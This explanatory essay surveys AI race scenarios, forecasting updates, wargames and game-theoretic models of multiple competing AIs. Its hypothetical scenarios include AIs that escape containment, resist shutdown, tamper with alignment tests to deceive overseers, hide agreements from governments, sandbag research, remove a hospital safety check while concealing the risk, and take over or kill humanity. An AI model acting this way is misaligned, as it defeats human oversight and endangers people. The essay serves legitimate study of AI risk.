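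Lifland retells both endings in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. If the committee votes to race, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, and government and industry hand over more and more decisions to it. In 2028 robots begin rapidly building more robots, and countries are afraid to hold back because a rival might put its AI in charge and overwhelm them. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, then appear to make peace by designing a joint successor that will run on special chips. In 2030, once they no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

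In the slowdown ending, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer kind of AI. The new AI seems aligned, and turns out to be, but the company has no time to make sure. The American AI later makes a deal with a misaligned Chinese one.

Lifland said the team tried for some time to write a slowdown that would still end well if alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but couldn't find a version with believable geopolitics. Their failure is weak evidence about the world, since the same few people supplied all the assumptions. But it agrees with Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety. The team's next big scenario, which Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed in July, therefore recommends that the major powers agree to a verified slowdown, in which several companies in several countries develop AI over perhaps a decade.

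### How the forecasters' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but later clarified that its team's median estimates at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, with about a one-in-five chance of even faster progress.

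The forecast dates first moved later, then earlier again. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median forward to mid-2028. In the same post, Kokotajlo reported that Lifland's median had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter.

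In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly one good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the world's best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

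METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the actual speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Other measures are behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they revised this to about 75% in July. Both comparisons could be right if AI helps researchers more than those quantities would suggest. But METR's estimate has a wide margin of error, and under the team's most aggressive model, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November was less than 4%. The new dates may still be right, but forecasts that move this far in three months are weak evidence on their own.

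The later scenario is set in 2027, like the earlier one, to make the two easier to compare. Its author thinks much of the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, provided that takeoff was fast.

### Three American companies a month apart

The later scenario is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Steven Veld wrote it during a research training programme, with Lifland and Kokotajlo closely involved in the choices. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both a month behind it at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind until China steals Agent-2, as in the earlier scenario.

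OpenBrain and NeuroMorph soon let their AIs reason in internal strings of numbers instead of readable text, which makes the AIs more capable but hides their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Elaris tries this too, but finds that bad behaviour becomes harder to catch and goes back to readable reasoning because its customers value reliability.

By May 2027 all the companies need money for chips and electricity, and the first to reach the market attracts customers and investors. Executives who want more time for testing are overruled. The new agents can do a large part of software engineering and other remote work, so profits and unemployment rise sharply. Then a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it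 had identified the risk of overdoses and not reported it.

Protests break out in several states, and NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their frontier models for national security evaluations, and approves $1.5 billion for research on how to understand and control AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. The extra compute helps NeuroMorph develop better methods for detecting deception inside a model. Elaris uses this research to build Elara-3, which reasons internally like its rivals' models but does not misbehave as Elaris's earlier attempts did, while OpenBrain extends its lead.

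In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is misaligned as before. This time Agent-4 expects that the company may shut it down, and a copy escapes to DeepCent without OpenBrain noticing. DeepCent's own model, Deep-1, is also misaligned. The two AIs join forces and make themselves dependent on each other, so that neither gains by betraying the other.

After the misalignment memo leaks in October, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge, partly out of concern about OpenBrain's safety practices, and keep Elara-3 as their main model. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment under Department of Energy supervision. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has removed the clearest evidence and draws attention to whatever looks suspicious about Elara-3,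 so the human experts find the results ambiguous.

The experts do agree that a misaligned model at this level could probably resist retraining, so a company that found one would have to shut it down and train a new model by different methods. The White House decides it can't keep running a model that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and orders OpenBrain to turn off Agent-4. Elara-3 continues under strict controls. In China, Deep-1 persuades many of the experts that the Americans rejected Agent-4 for refusing to serve their ambitions. DeepCent still freezes its copies as a precaution, but by then it has learned enough from them to overtake the United States.

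In November, the President responds by using emergency powers to force OpenBrain to sell most of its compute to Elaris. More than 300,000 automated researchers now work on improving Elara-3, and 20% of the company's compute goes to alignment and control. The United States has gone from three leading companies to one in about a month.

Agent-4 survives outside American and Chinese control, and copies of it become available to anyone with enough chips. It offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States wants to dominate the world and will soon have the AI to do so. The United States threatens sanctions against any state that accepts, and offers 15% of its AI compute to states that allow inspections of their data centres. It gives its closest allies votes on the most important decisions about American AI. More than a dozen states, including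 Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the terms and start using Agent-4. As tensions rise, some of them let it control weapons.

On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained the lead and is tempted to ignore the warning, but Elara-3 advises its leaders to make a deal. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further. Agent-4 and DeepCent's model, now called Deep-2, had hoped for a war that would give them a chance to take over, but they contact Elara-3 to negotiate instead.

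They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The governments sign a public treaty on AI arms control, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't tell their host governments about the division of space. By the end of 2028, a new AI called Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces both agreements. In the following decades, humanity settles its quarter of space under a US-led world government, having permanently lost the rest.

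### What the extra companies changed

Veld changed two main things from *AI 2027*, the number of close competitors and whether Agent-4 resists shutdown. He also assumed that alignment is slightly easier, the American government responds somewhat more competently, and AI persuasion and manipulation matter more. Comparing the two scenarios' outcomes therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding two companies. Separating the two main changes would require a version with three companies and an obedient Agent-4, and another with one company and an Agent-4 that resists shutdown.

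Each step in the story does depend more on some assumptions than on others, however. The table is a judgement about which ones.

| Event | Part played by the number of companies | Part played by other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early release and the hospital deaths | Large: the companies compete for revenue and investment | Small, though a competent government makes better use of the warning |
| An aligned American model | Large: three companies make three attempts | Large: alignment is easier |
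| AIs testing each other | Large: the government needs a comparable model from another company | Manipulation by Agent-4 makes the results ambiguous |
| The forced sale to Elaris | Large: there is a safer company to sell to | The government has to be willing to act quickly |
| Agent-4's spread to other states | Small: a lone leader's model could also escape | Large: Agent-4 resists shutdown and is persuasive |
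| The attack and the nuclear threats | Small | Large: they follow from Agent-4's spread |
| The bargain | It needs an aligned AI on one side, which three attempts make more likely | Resistance gives Agent-4 something to bargain with |

Kokotajlo regards Agent-4's resistance as correcting a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In a comment published with Veld's scenario, he writes that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in that ending when people decide to shut it down. If he is right, a single leading company would also face an AI that resists shutdown, and might not have an Elara-3 to fall back on. Most of the geopolitical crisis in Veld's story is therefore little evidence about whether three companies are more dangerous than one.

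The effects of easier alignment and of extra companies are harder to separate. Suppose each company independently has a 10% chance of building an aligned AI. The chance that at least one of three succeeds is then 27%. If alignment is easier and each company has a 20% chance, that rises to 49%. So both assumptions help explain Elaris's success with Elara-3. Veld says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. The attempts in his story also aren't independent, since Elaris builds on NeuroMorph's research.

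### Race pressure, early release and a greater variety of AIs

Veld names three main consequences of a close race between several companies. Each company is more reluctant to slow down, powerful AI reaches the public sooner because companies need revenue, and there are more kinds of powerful AI, with different tendencies.

He considers race pressure harmful because it moves compute from safety to capabilities, but it has little effect in his scenario. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends only 3% of its compute on alignment even though its domestic rivals are months behind, so closer competition can't take much more away. If a company with a comfortable lead would actually spend 20% and one with close rivals 3%, his comparison leaves out most of the damage that game theorists expect from a close race. His scenario is therefore a better guide to the possible benefits of having several leading companies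 than to the harms.

The trailing companies in his scenario also behave differently from the teams in the 2013 model, where a team that is behind can win by cutting safety. NeuroMorph and Elaris spend a larger share of their compute on safety than the leader, so they fall further behind. They win because the government shuts down the leader's model and gives them its chips. Competition rewards caution in this story only because someone outside the race can tell, at least roughly, which company is safer, and acts in time.

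Veld thinks early release probably reduces both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that a few people end up with too much power. People who have seen what AI can do are more likely to demand scrutiny and pay for safety research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 to itself, and the public gets a smaller version of Agent-3 in July. The agents in Veld's story come out only a month or two earlier. Opinion changes because one of them kills people and investigators can trace the deaths to the model. Voters and officials therefore already have a reason to believe the memo about Agent-4 when it leaks.

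Release might do much less good without such an accident, and not every accident would be on a scale that helps. The hospital deaths are few enough for society to absorb, and Congress responds with sensible measures. A company could also avoid giving any warning by keeping its best model private and selling an older one. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research models private, though the need for revenue, which Veld relies on, gives companies a reason to release them.

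A commenter under the scenario doubts that four deaths would change anything, noting that polls rank AI among the least important issues and that only 28% of respondents in one survey knew that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. The commenter guesses that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to cause the shift that Veld describes, and that the response would probably be a bad policy anyway. The polls show what people knew and cared about at the time, which can change fast when people are losing their jobs, as they are in the story. But the objection does identify a weakness in the scenario, because if the deaths are in the news for only a day, the government may well respond to the memo as slowly as the commenter expects.

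Veld is least sure about the effect of variety. Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one powerful AI is aligned, and also that at least one is not. If each company has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, three independent attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one aligned AI and the same chance of at least one misaligned AI. The outcome then depends on which kind does better against the other.

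### What each kind of AI has in its favour

According to Veld, an aligned AI benefits when people learn the truth about it. Elara-3 really is aligned, so the evidence about it is consistent, while Agent-4 has to maintain a false story that further testing might expose. People will also help an AI they recognise as aligned. In the scenario, human support gives Elara-3 most of America's chips, which it uses to make up for its late start.

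Misaligned AIs benefit from being willing to do harm. Attacking may be easier than defending in some fields, possibly including biology and computer security, and an AI willing to hurt people can concentrate on those fields. It also doesn't have to ask permission. Elara-3 must consult people before important decisions and won't consider breaking the law, whereas Agent-4 helps criminal groups so that frightened governments will turn to it for protection.

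In the story these advantages nearly balance. The alignment tests do not clearly reveal the truth, and Agent-4 persuades more than a dozen governments to ignore the warnings. Veld thinks that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have won if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them. In his account compute is the decisive advantage, and the aligned AI got it because the United States had most of the chips and chose to give them to the right company. If officials had misread the ambiguous test results and backed Agent-4, human support would have strengthened the wrong side.

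He also argues that honesty in one model can help preserve honesty in the next. Elaris had trained an earlier model to be truthful about its own behaviour, so the developers noticed when that model's alignment began to drift and corrected it before building Elara-3. OpenBrain lacked this advantage because Agent-4's predecessors were honest only where the company could check their answers. Small differences in early caution could thus lead to large differences later. But Veld calls the process brittle, because other goals that emerge in training can outweigh honesty.

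### The bargain between the AIs

Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three-quarters of space even though they would probably lose a war. In November they estimated their chance of taking over at only 10%. Veld attributes the generous terms to Elara-3's dislike of killing and its aversion to risk, which it shares with the people it represents. Elara-3 would rather have a small part of the universe for certain than gamble on getting all of it.

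If the 10% estimate is right, and ignoring the harm of the war itself, fighting gives humanity a 90% chance of all of space and a 10% chance of nothing. A guaranteed quarter is better only if humanity is so risk-averse that it values having everything at most about 11% more than having a quarter (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). Many people might have that preference, since a quarter of the universe is already more than they can imagine using. Someone who values every galaxy equally would refuse the deal. Counting the deaths in a war would make the deal more attractive, and so would a higher estimate of the enemy's chances.

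Each side also needs reason to believe the other will keep its promise. Elara-3 could accept the deal, grow far more capable and then destroy its rivals, while Agent-4 could use the pause to build better weapons. For the first few months, both sides therefore rely on crude measures that inspectors can check by sight. The signatories shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, while the United States carries out mass surveillance to catch hidden weapons work. Only 13% of AI compute had been serving outside users, which limits the damage, but the economy still falls into disarray.

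Consensus-1 replaces these measures once factories have made enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. The AIs trust it because they designed it. Most governments trust it because they are less intelligent than its designers and have few alternatives to war. It later turns out to serve an agreement that the governments never saw. In a LessWrong discussion of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, one reader writes that Consensus-1 would stop Deep-2 and Agent-4 from using more than their shares, leave people to divide theirs through companies and markets, and send robotic police after anyone who broke the rules.

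That makes Consensus-1 very close to what Bostrom called a singleton, since no rival can challenge it. The scenario starts with more competitors than *AI 2027* but still ends with one enforcer. Veld was surprised that his ending came so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He took the idea from *AI 2027*, so he doesn't know whether the similarity comes from the situation or from his lack of imagination.

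Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project blog, accuses Veld of assuming that people remain in charge. In this reader's view, the order to shut down Agent-4 would be just for show, and Consensus-1 would mean the end of human agency. Veld already partly concedes the second point, since in his story the AIs write the terms and most governments don't learn what they are. The White House does know about the bargain and approves it, but that approval may not be worth much, because the only adviser who understands the alternatives is a party to the deal.

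### How much a scenario can settle

Kokotajlo finds Veld's sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. The United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have started. Kokotajlo still takes the story seriously because similar things often happen in the role-play exercises that the project runs. Veld says the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed, followed by a world war and an attempted takeover. He wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out, so the happy ending is not evidence that such bargains usually succeed.

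Some criticism of *AI 2027* anticipated Veld's changes. *AI 2027 Response* objects that the story focuses on two competitors and overlooks companies such as Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, whose political influence would make nationalisation harder. It also doubts that two AIs of very unequal power would cooperate easily. Veld adds the missing companies, but his President still merges them within weeks, with little resistance. Real companies would presumably go to court, lobby Congress or threaten to move abroad, and in a fast takeoff a two-month delay could decide the outcome.

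A detailed story is also almost certain to be wrong in some part. If a plot has ten turning points and each has a 70% chance of going as written, the chance that all ten do is about 3%. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to choose the most likely option on the big questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details that they knew were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in *AI 2027*.

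Choosing the most likely event at every step would be a different mistake, because it would leave out surprises. Lifland imagines a 3% chance of something extraordinary each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option would never include such an event, although the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few surprises.

Writing a scenario can still expose gaps that a general argument hides. Kokotajlo had not carefully considered what two misaligned AIs would do if one came under the other's control until Veld had to decide what happened next in the story. Veld became more convinced that it is important to have hardware that lets inspectors check what chips are doing, because the treaty in his scenario would have failed if nobody had developed that hardware beforehand. Such discoveries are useful even to people who reject the plot,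 but two stories from one small group can't show how often a close race ends well. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, which could bring in other people's assumptions.

By late 2026, Veld's starting point looked more realistic than *AI 2027*'s for the United States, where three companies were too close to rank with confidence, but less realistic for China, whose best released models were about three months behind rather than more than six. Another of Veld's readers wants future scenarios to name the real companies, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic behave differently and the story should depend on which of them is ahead. In Veld's version, the least careful company leads and a more careful one is close enough to replace it. If Elaris had been a month ahead of OpenBrain instead, the government might not have needed to force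 a sale, but OpenBrain would have had the stronger reason to cut corners.

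## What role-play exercises of an AI race have shown

In role-play exercises, also called tabletop exercises or wargames, each player acts for a company, a government or an AI, whereas in a written scenario a few people decide how every government and company reacts. A facilitator decides the results of the players' moves. In the largest series of games about an AI race, the players usually keep racing, and when they stop, it is usually too late. It is less clear how much we can learn from this about real governments, because the organisers choose where the game begins, how fast AI improves and often how likely the AI is to be misaligned.

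### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising combines the races between countries and between companies in one game. Some teams play states, mainly the United States and China, while others play developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn, teams decide what to research and which policies to pursue. By 2024, the facilitators had run 43 games over four years.

Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Computer security mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

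These patterns come from the facilitators' own experience. They had seen far more games than any player, but they had also run them, and any who expected races to end badly may remember the games that did most clearly. The games were also played when players had to imagine AI that does research. Players in late 2026 can read the companies' own figures on AI doing research, and might act differently.

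### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen the weights and can run its own copy. The team chose this moment because it is the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. Some later versions start in 2028, 2029 or 2030, but always a few months before AI research is automated. The exercise can therefore show what people do in a close race, but not whether one will develop.

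A game lasts about four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a run with about a dozen people. One played the President, another played the chief of staff, and one represented the whole AI safety community. Other runs also have players for China, the AI companies and Europe.

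Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, which produced an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, in which AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would presumably have better plans than his.

Kokotajlo's team had run about 100 exercises by July 2026, when he summed up the results on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). He said that the standard game usually brings a race between the United States and China, another among the American companies, and a power struggle between the companies and the President. Other countries notice late that they are about to lose all influence. The public gets very angry but rarely achieves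 much. After six or seven turns, or about a year of game time, there is superintelligence, which could easily take over if it is misaligned. By then, to beat their rivals, people have let the AIs improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more.

If the AIs turn out to be aligned, the remaining question is who controls them. According to the description of The Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), many of the games end with one person taking over the world. Every game includes cyberattacks. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

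In one game, the AIs at several companies warned everyone they could that they probably couldn't align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster, because otherwise a rival would win. The 2013 race model predicts this behaviour for close competitors, but in the game even a credible warning from the AIs themselves didn't change it. This is only one game, though, and many people who play these games already know the theory. In another game, the AIs were misaligned and didn't know how to make their successors loyal to them, so they deliberately slowed their own research while the humans urged them on.

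### Treaties that come too late

Kokotajlo commented on Veld's scenario that sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens quite often in the exercises. On the podcast, he said that the United States and China agree on radical measures such as unplugging their data centres, but not in most games. They tend to do so after a particular shock, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and usually too late to matter. The games therefore support the upheaval and treaty in Veld's story better than its fairly happy ending.

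By Kokotajlo's count from memory, only three or four games in a hundred reached much the same position, which no organiser had asked for. An international agreement had shut down most data centres, and a consortium was working out how to continue safely. The United States or China, or both, had a secret project running on a small number of smuggled chips. A rogue AI, whose escape had prompted the agreement, was moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. The AI was the smartest mind on the planet but had hardly any compute, while the consortium had nearly all the compute but trouble coordinating. The games ran out of time before it was clear who would win.

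He cites the Trump administration as evidence that governments can change course quickly. It went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a halt to a deployment of Claude, over concerns that users could get around the model's safeguards. But it is much easier for one government to act on one company's product than to agree with a rival power to switch off data centres.

About ten of the exercises instead began with the United States and China informally agreed on a slowdown like the one the team recommends. The players still had to settle the details and decide whether to go through with it. These games went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the countries limited only the amount of compute used for AI development, regardless of its purpose. They kept tightening the limit, so alignment research made little progress for years. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions,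 raced to superintelligence, and lost control of it. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

If three of ten games went badly, a simple confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The organisers also supplied the initial agreement, which is the hardest step, so even success in every game would not show that such a deal is likely. The failures are more useful than the average because they show how a slowdown could go wrong after both countries have agreed to it.

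In another variant, China was the cautious country. Its leaders were competent and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, while everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality. The AIs won easily, whereas the humans easily won the version with a cautious and competent United States. A participant in both games said that China had little to offer a leading country that wasn't worried about losing control. China couldn't get Brazil to support its proposal because Brazil was afraid of opposing the United States. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively, though the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time.

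One game of each kind is too few to show whether a deal requires the leader to want it, but the idea is plausible even without the games. A leader who expects to win anyway gains little from a follower's offer to stop. This reverses the roles in what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, since here the follower would like to pause and the leader wants to race.

### What RAND's exercises test

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, all the players are on the same side. They act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. They receive a scenario, discuss it in a meeting chaired by a simulated National Security Advisor, and recommend a response. Girven, writing for the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per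 run.

The scenario closest to a multipolar race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes its two turns. In the first, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

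The players had to judge two technical claims that they couldn't easily check, China's timetable and the company's announcement. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a chance to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about what the United States would lose if China reached AGI first. Those who thought the first to reach it would keep a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

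Game theorists usually assume that each state has a single view of how bad a catastrophe would be. In these role-play exercises, people on one committee held very different views and based their recommendations on them. A government's policy could therefore depend on which people take part in the decision, which would make it hard for a rival to predict.

Nobody in Two Moonshots plays China or the company, so the exercise can't show how a race develops as each side responds to the other. It is better evidence of how American officials might reason when the news arrives. Most of RAND's other published scenarios have less to do with a race. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, cover ten runs about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants,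 including senior government officials.

### How much the organisers put in

The share of games that end in an AI takeover is weak evidence of how likely a takeover is, because it depends on someone's opinion about whether the AI would be misaligned. When a die decides, the organisers choose the odds. As an invented example, suppose the AI is misaligned on four faces out of six, and misaligned AIs take over in 90% of the games they appear in. Then 60% of all games end in a takeover. If a more optimistic organiser makes only two faces misaligned, the figure falls to 30% without any player acting differently. In some runs, the person playing the AI decided whether it was aligned, so the result depended on that player's opinion instead of the organisers'.

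Players' choices are more informative when they don't know the result of the roll. They could refuse to let AIs improve themselves, but they usually don't. A facilitator still has to decide whether a precaution works, though, and the AI's powers are partly a matter of taste. The player who compared the cautious-China and cautious-America games came away thinking AIs can effectively take over by persuasion well before they are superhuman at it, but added that real AIs may be less persuasive.

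The number of competing AIs also depends partly on the game's rules. The cautious-China game in principle had thousands or millions of AI factions with different goals. The five largest held about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people, so the game could treat the world as having one to four factions. That may be a fair simplification if a company runs most of its AIs on the same instructions. A commenter who had read about the game but not played it expected a much more fragmented world, where copies of one model pursue whatever goals their users give them, but a game with a dozen players can hardly represent that.

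The exercises and *AI 2027* don't confirm each other, because each shaped the other. The AI Futures Project says about 25 exercises informed the scenario, and the standard game in turn starts from the scenario and uses its pace. Kokotajlo says it's no coincidence that the games usually resemble the scenario.

The choice of players also limits what these exercises can show. Someone who volunteers an afternoon to simulate an AI catastrophe probably takes the idea more seriously than the average minister. A real president also has staff, has months rather than half-hours to decide, and can lose an election. Adversaries are especially hard to play, and an American playing the Chinese government mostly shows how Americans expect it to act. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) notes that expert role-players can be fairly effective, but that the method is expensive, hard to scale,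 and limited by the availability and biases of analysts.

Players also miss options. When a reader of *AI 2027* suggested some strategies, one of the organisers agreed they were plausible and said none had come up in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. When players try something unusual, the facilitator has to improvise. One participant found this frustrating both in a session of the AI Futures game that took more than six hours and in a similar game that took an hour and a half. They felt they had learned about as much from the shorter one.

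### What would carry over to real decisions

A finding is more believable if it doesn't depend on the exercise's contested rules. RAND's players had no good way to check a company's claim to have reached AGI, which would be a problem whatever the AI later did. Checking is also hard outside the game. Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR could estimate how much the company's research had sped up only within a wide range. A government with only days to respond to a company it hasn't studied would know much less.

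Organisers could test whether close competition makes people more reckless by randomly assigning groups to a game with one leading company or a game with three, while keeping the dice, rules and facilitators the same. They would need about 42 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30% and 60% bad endings. The AI Futures Project has already run more games than that in total, but it varied the starting points and rules because it used the games to explore possibilities and write scenarios. Ideally, several organisations would run the test, with facilitators who disagree about AI risk and write down their predictions beforehand.

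AI players could make such tests much easier to run. The George Mason report describes a NATO wargame set in the Arctic that tested AI as the simulated adversary instead of as an assistant to the human players. An AI can play the same crisis hundreds of times, whereas senior officials rarely have time to take part. But today's models were probably trained on *AI 2027* and extensive commentary on it, so a model that plays the President may simply be repeating the expected storyline.

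## Whether several developers or AIs are safer than one

In the role-play exercises, players usually kept racing because they feared a rival. In Veld's scenario, a rival also saves the United States, because Elaris has a safer AI ready when the leader's AI turns out to be misaligned. A close competitor can therefore be both a danger and a safeguard. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the competitors are AIs or the companies that build them. Several AIs could keep each other in check or divide the world among themselves. Several companies could push each other to rush, but they could also stop any one of them from seizing power.

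### When an AI would attack its rivals

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many power-seeking AIs to one, partly because some of them may be aligned. They also argue that even if most are misaligned, people might keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. The main danger they see is a long war between AIs, with humanity as a "civilian casualty". They accept that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on the alignment of a single AI.

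Their simplest model, in which the first AI wins if it can attack before the second has prepared a defence, assumes that the first AI always attacks. In later versions it weighs the odds, and attacks if

pV + (1 − p)F > N.

Here *p* is the AI's chance of winning, *V* is the value it puts on victory, *F* the value of a failed attack, and *N* the value of leaving the rival alone. In an invented example, *V* is 1 and *N* is 0.6. If failure does the AI little harm, so that *F* is 0.5, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 20%. If failure means ruin and *F* is 0, it needs a chance above 60%.

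Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first AI to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of a useful trading partner. A rival left alone may get in its way, or overtake it and attack first. They also think the chance of winning could be high. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. The defender has the advantage only when it can find and fix nearly all the flaws. In one of their illustrations, an AI expects its rival to be months behind and an attack to take days, and it estimates its chance of winning at 92% or more.

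Extra rivals make an attack less attractive. If an AI has a 90% chance of beating each rival and the contests are independent, its chance of beating five rivals is only 59%, just below the 60% threshold in the example. Uncertainty about who is ahead has a similar effect. If an AI expects to win 90% of the time when it leads and 10% when it trails, and thinks the two are equally likely, it puts its chance at 50%. It also has more reason to fear an attack and to spend its effort on defence. Political scientists usually think that rivals avoid war more easily when they know each other's strength, because they can then strike a bargain, but these models don't include bargaining.

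These results suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker, keeping AIs unsure of their rivals' strength, and fixing software flaws before release. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are less sure about encouraging more AI projects, which would shorten the lag between AIs but also make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AIs. Greater variety among AIs makes a single attack less likely to disable them all, but also makes a single alignment method less likely to work on all of them.

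Their simplest model does not depend on takeoff speed, but takeoff speed affects how much protection extra rivals provide. In a fast takeoff, the leader may be able to defeat its rivals one by one before they are strong enough to fight back.

### Why a balance might last

Some people expect several AIs to coexist for a long time, mainly because a leader would struggle to pull far ahead. If training a successor takes three to six months, and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader can finish at most one round of self-improvement before the rival reaches the point where the leader started. Returns also seem to diminish. To lower a language model's loss by a fixed amount, developers have to multiply their compute and data, and the field's steady progress has required rapidly growing inputs. New power plants and chip factories take years to build, even for a company with excellent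 AI.

The leader would then have to turn its intelligence into control over others. A cyberattack that sabotages a rival's training might be quick. Gaining enough money or political influence to shut rivals out would probably take years, and by then the rivals would have gone through the same takeoff. A leader could also outgrow everyone, since larger AIs could earn more and buy more chips. But its rivals can see this coming and form an alliance, as European states did against France under Louis XIV and again under Napoleon.

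An alliance of followers can balance the leader only if the leader is not too far ahead. Two or three followers together might match a leader one doubling of capability ahead of them, but a handful probably can't match one four doublings ahead. The forecast of a lasting balance therefore assumes that the leader's lead is no longer than roughly the time capability takes to double. Allies also need time to notice the danger and agree on a response.

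The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The top three American companies were too close to rank with confidence, which favours a balance. But Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed, so returns were not diminishing fast enough to slow it down. The argument about training times is also weaker if an AI can improve without a new training run, because such improvements might take days. For example, it could rewrite the software around its model or learn continuously as people do.

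Even a lasting balance might be bad for people. An AI that devotes some of its effort to human needs grows more slowly than one that devotes everything to growth. Suppose two AIs start at the same size, the second doubles in size every year, and the first grows at 90% of that exponential rate. After ten years the first is half as large as the second, and after 20 years it is a quarter as large. Competition could reduce human influence in this way even if most AIs were aligned at the start. This would be slow, though, and the AIs or their owners could agree to limit it.

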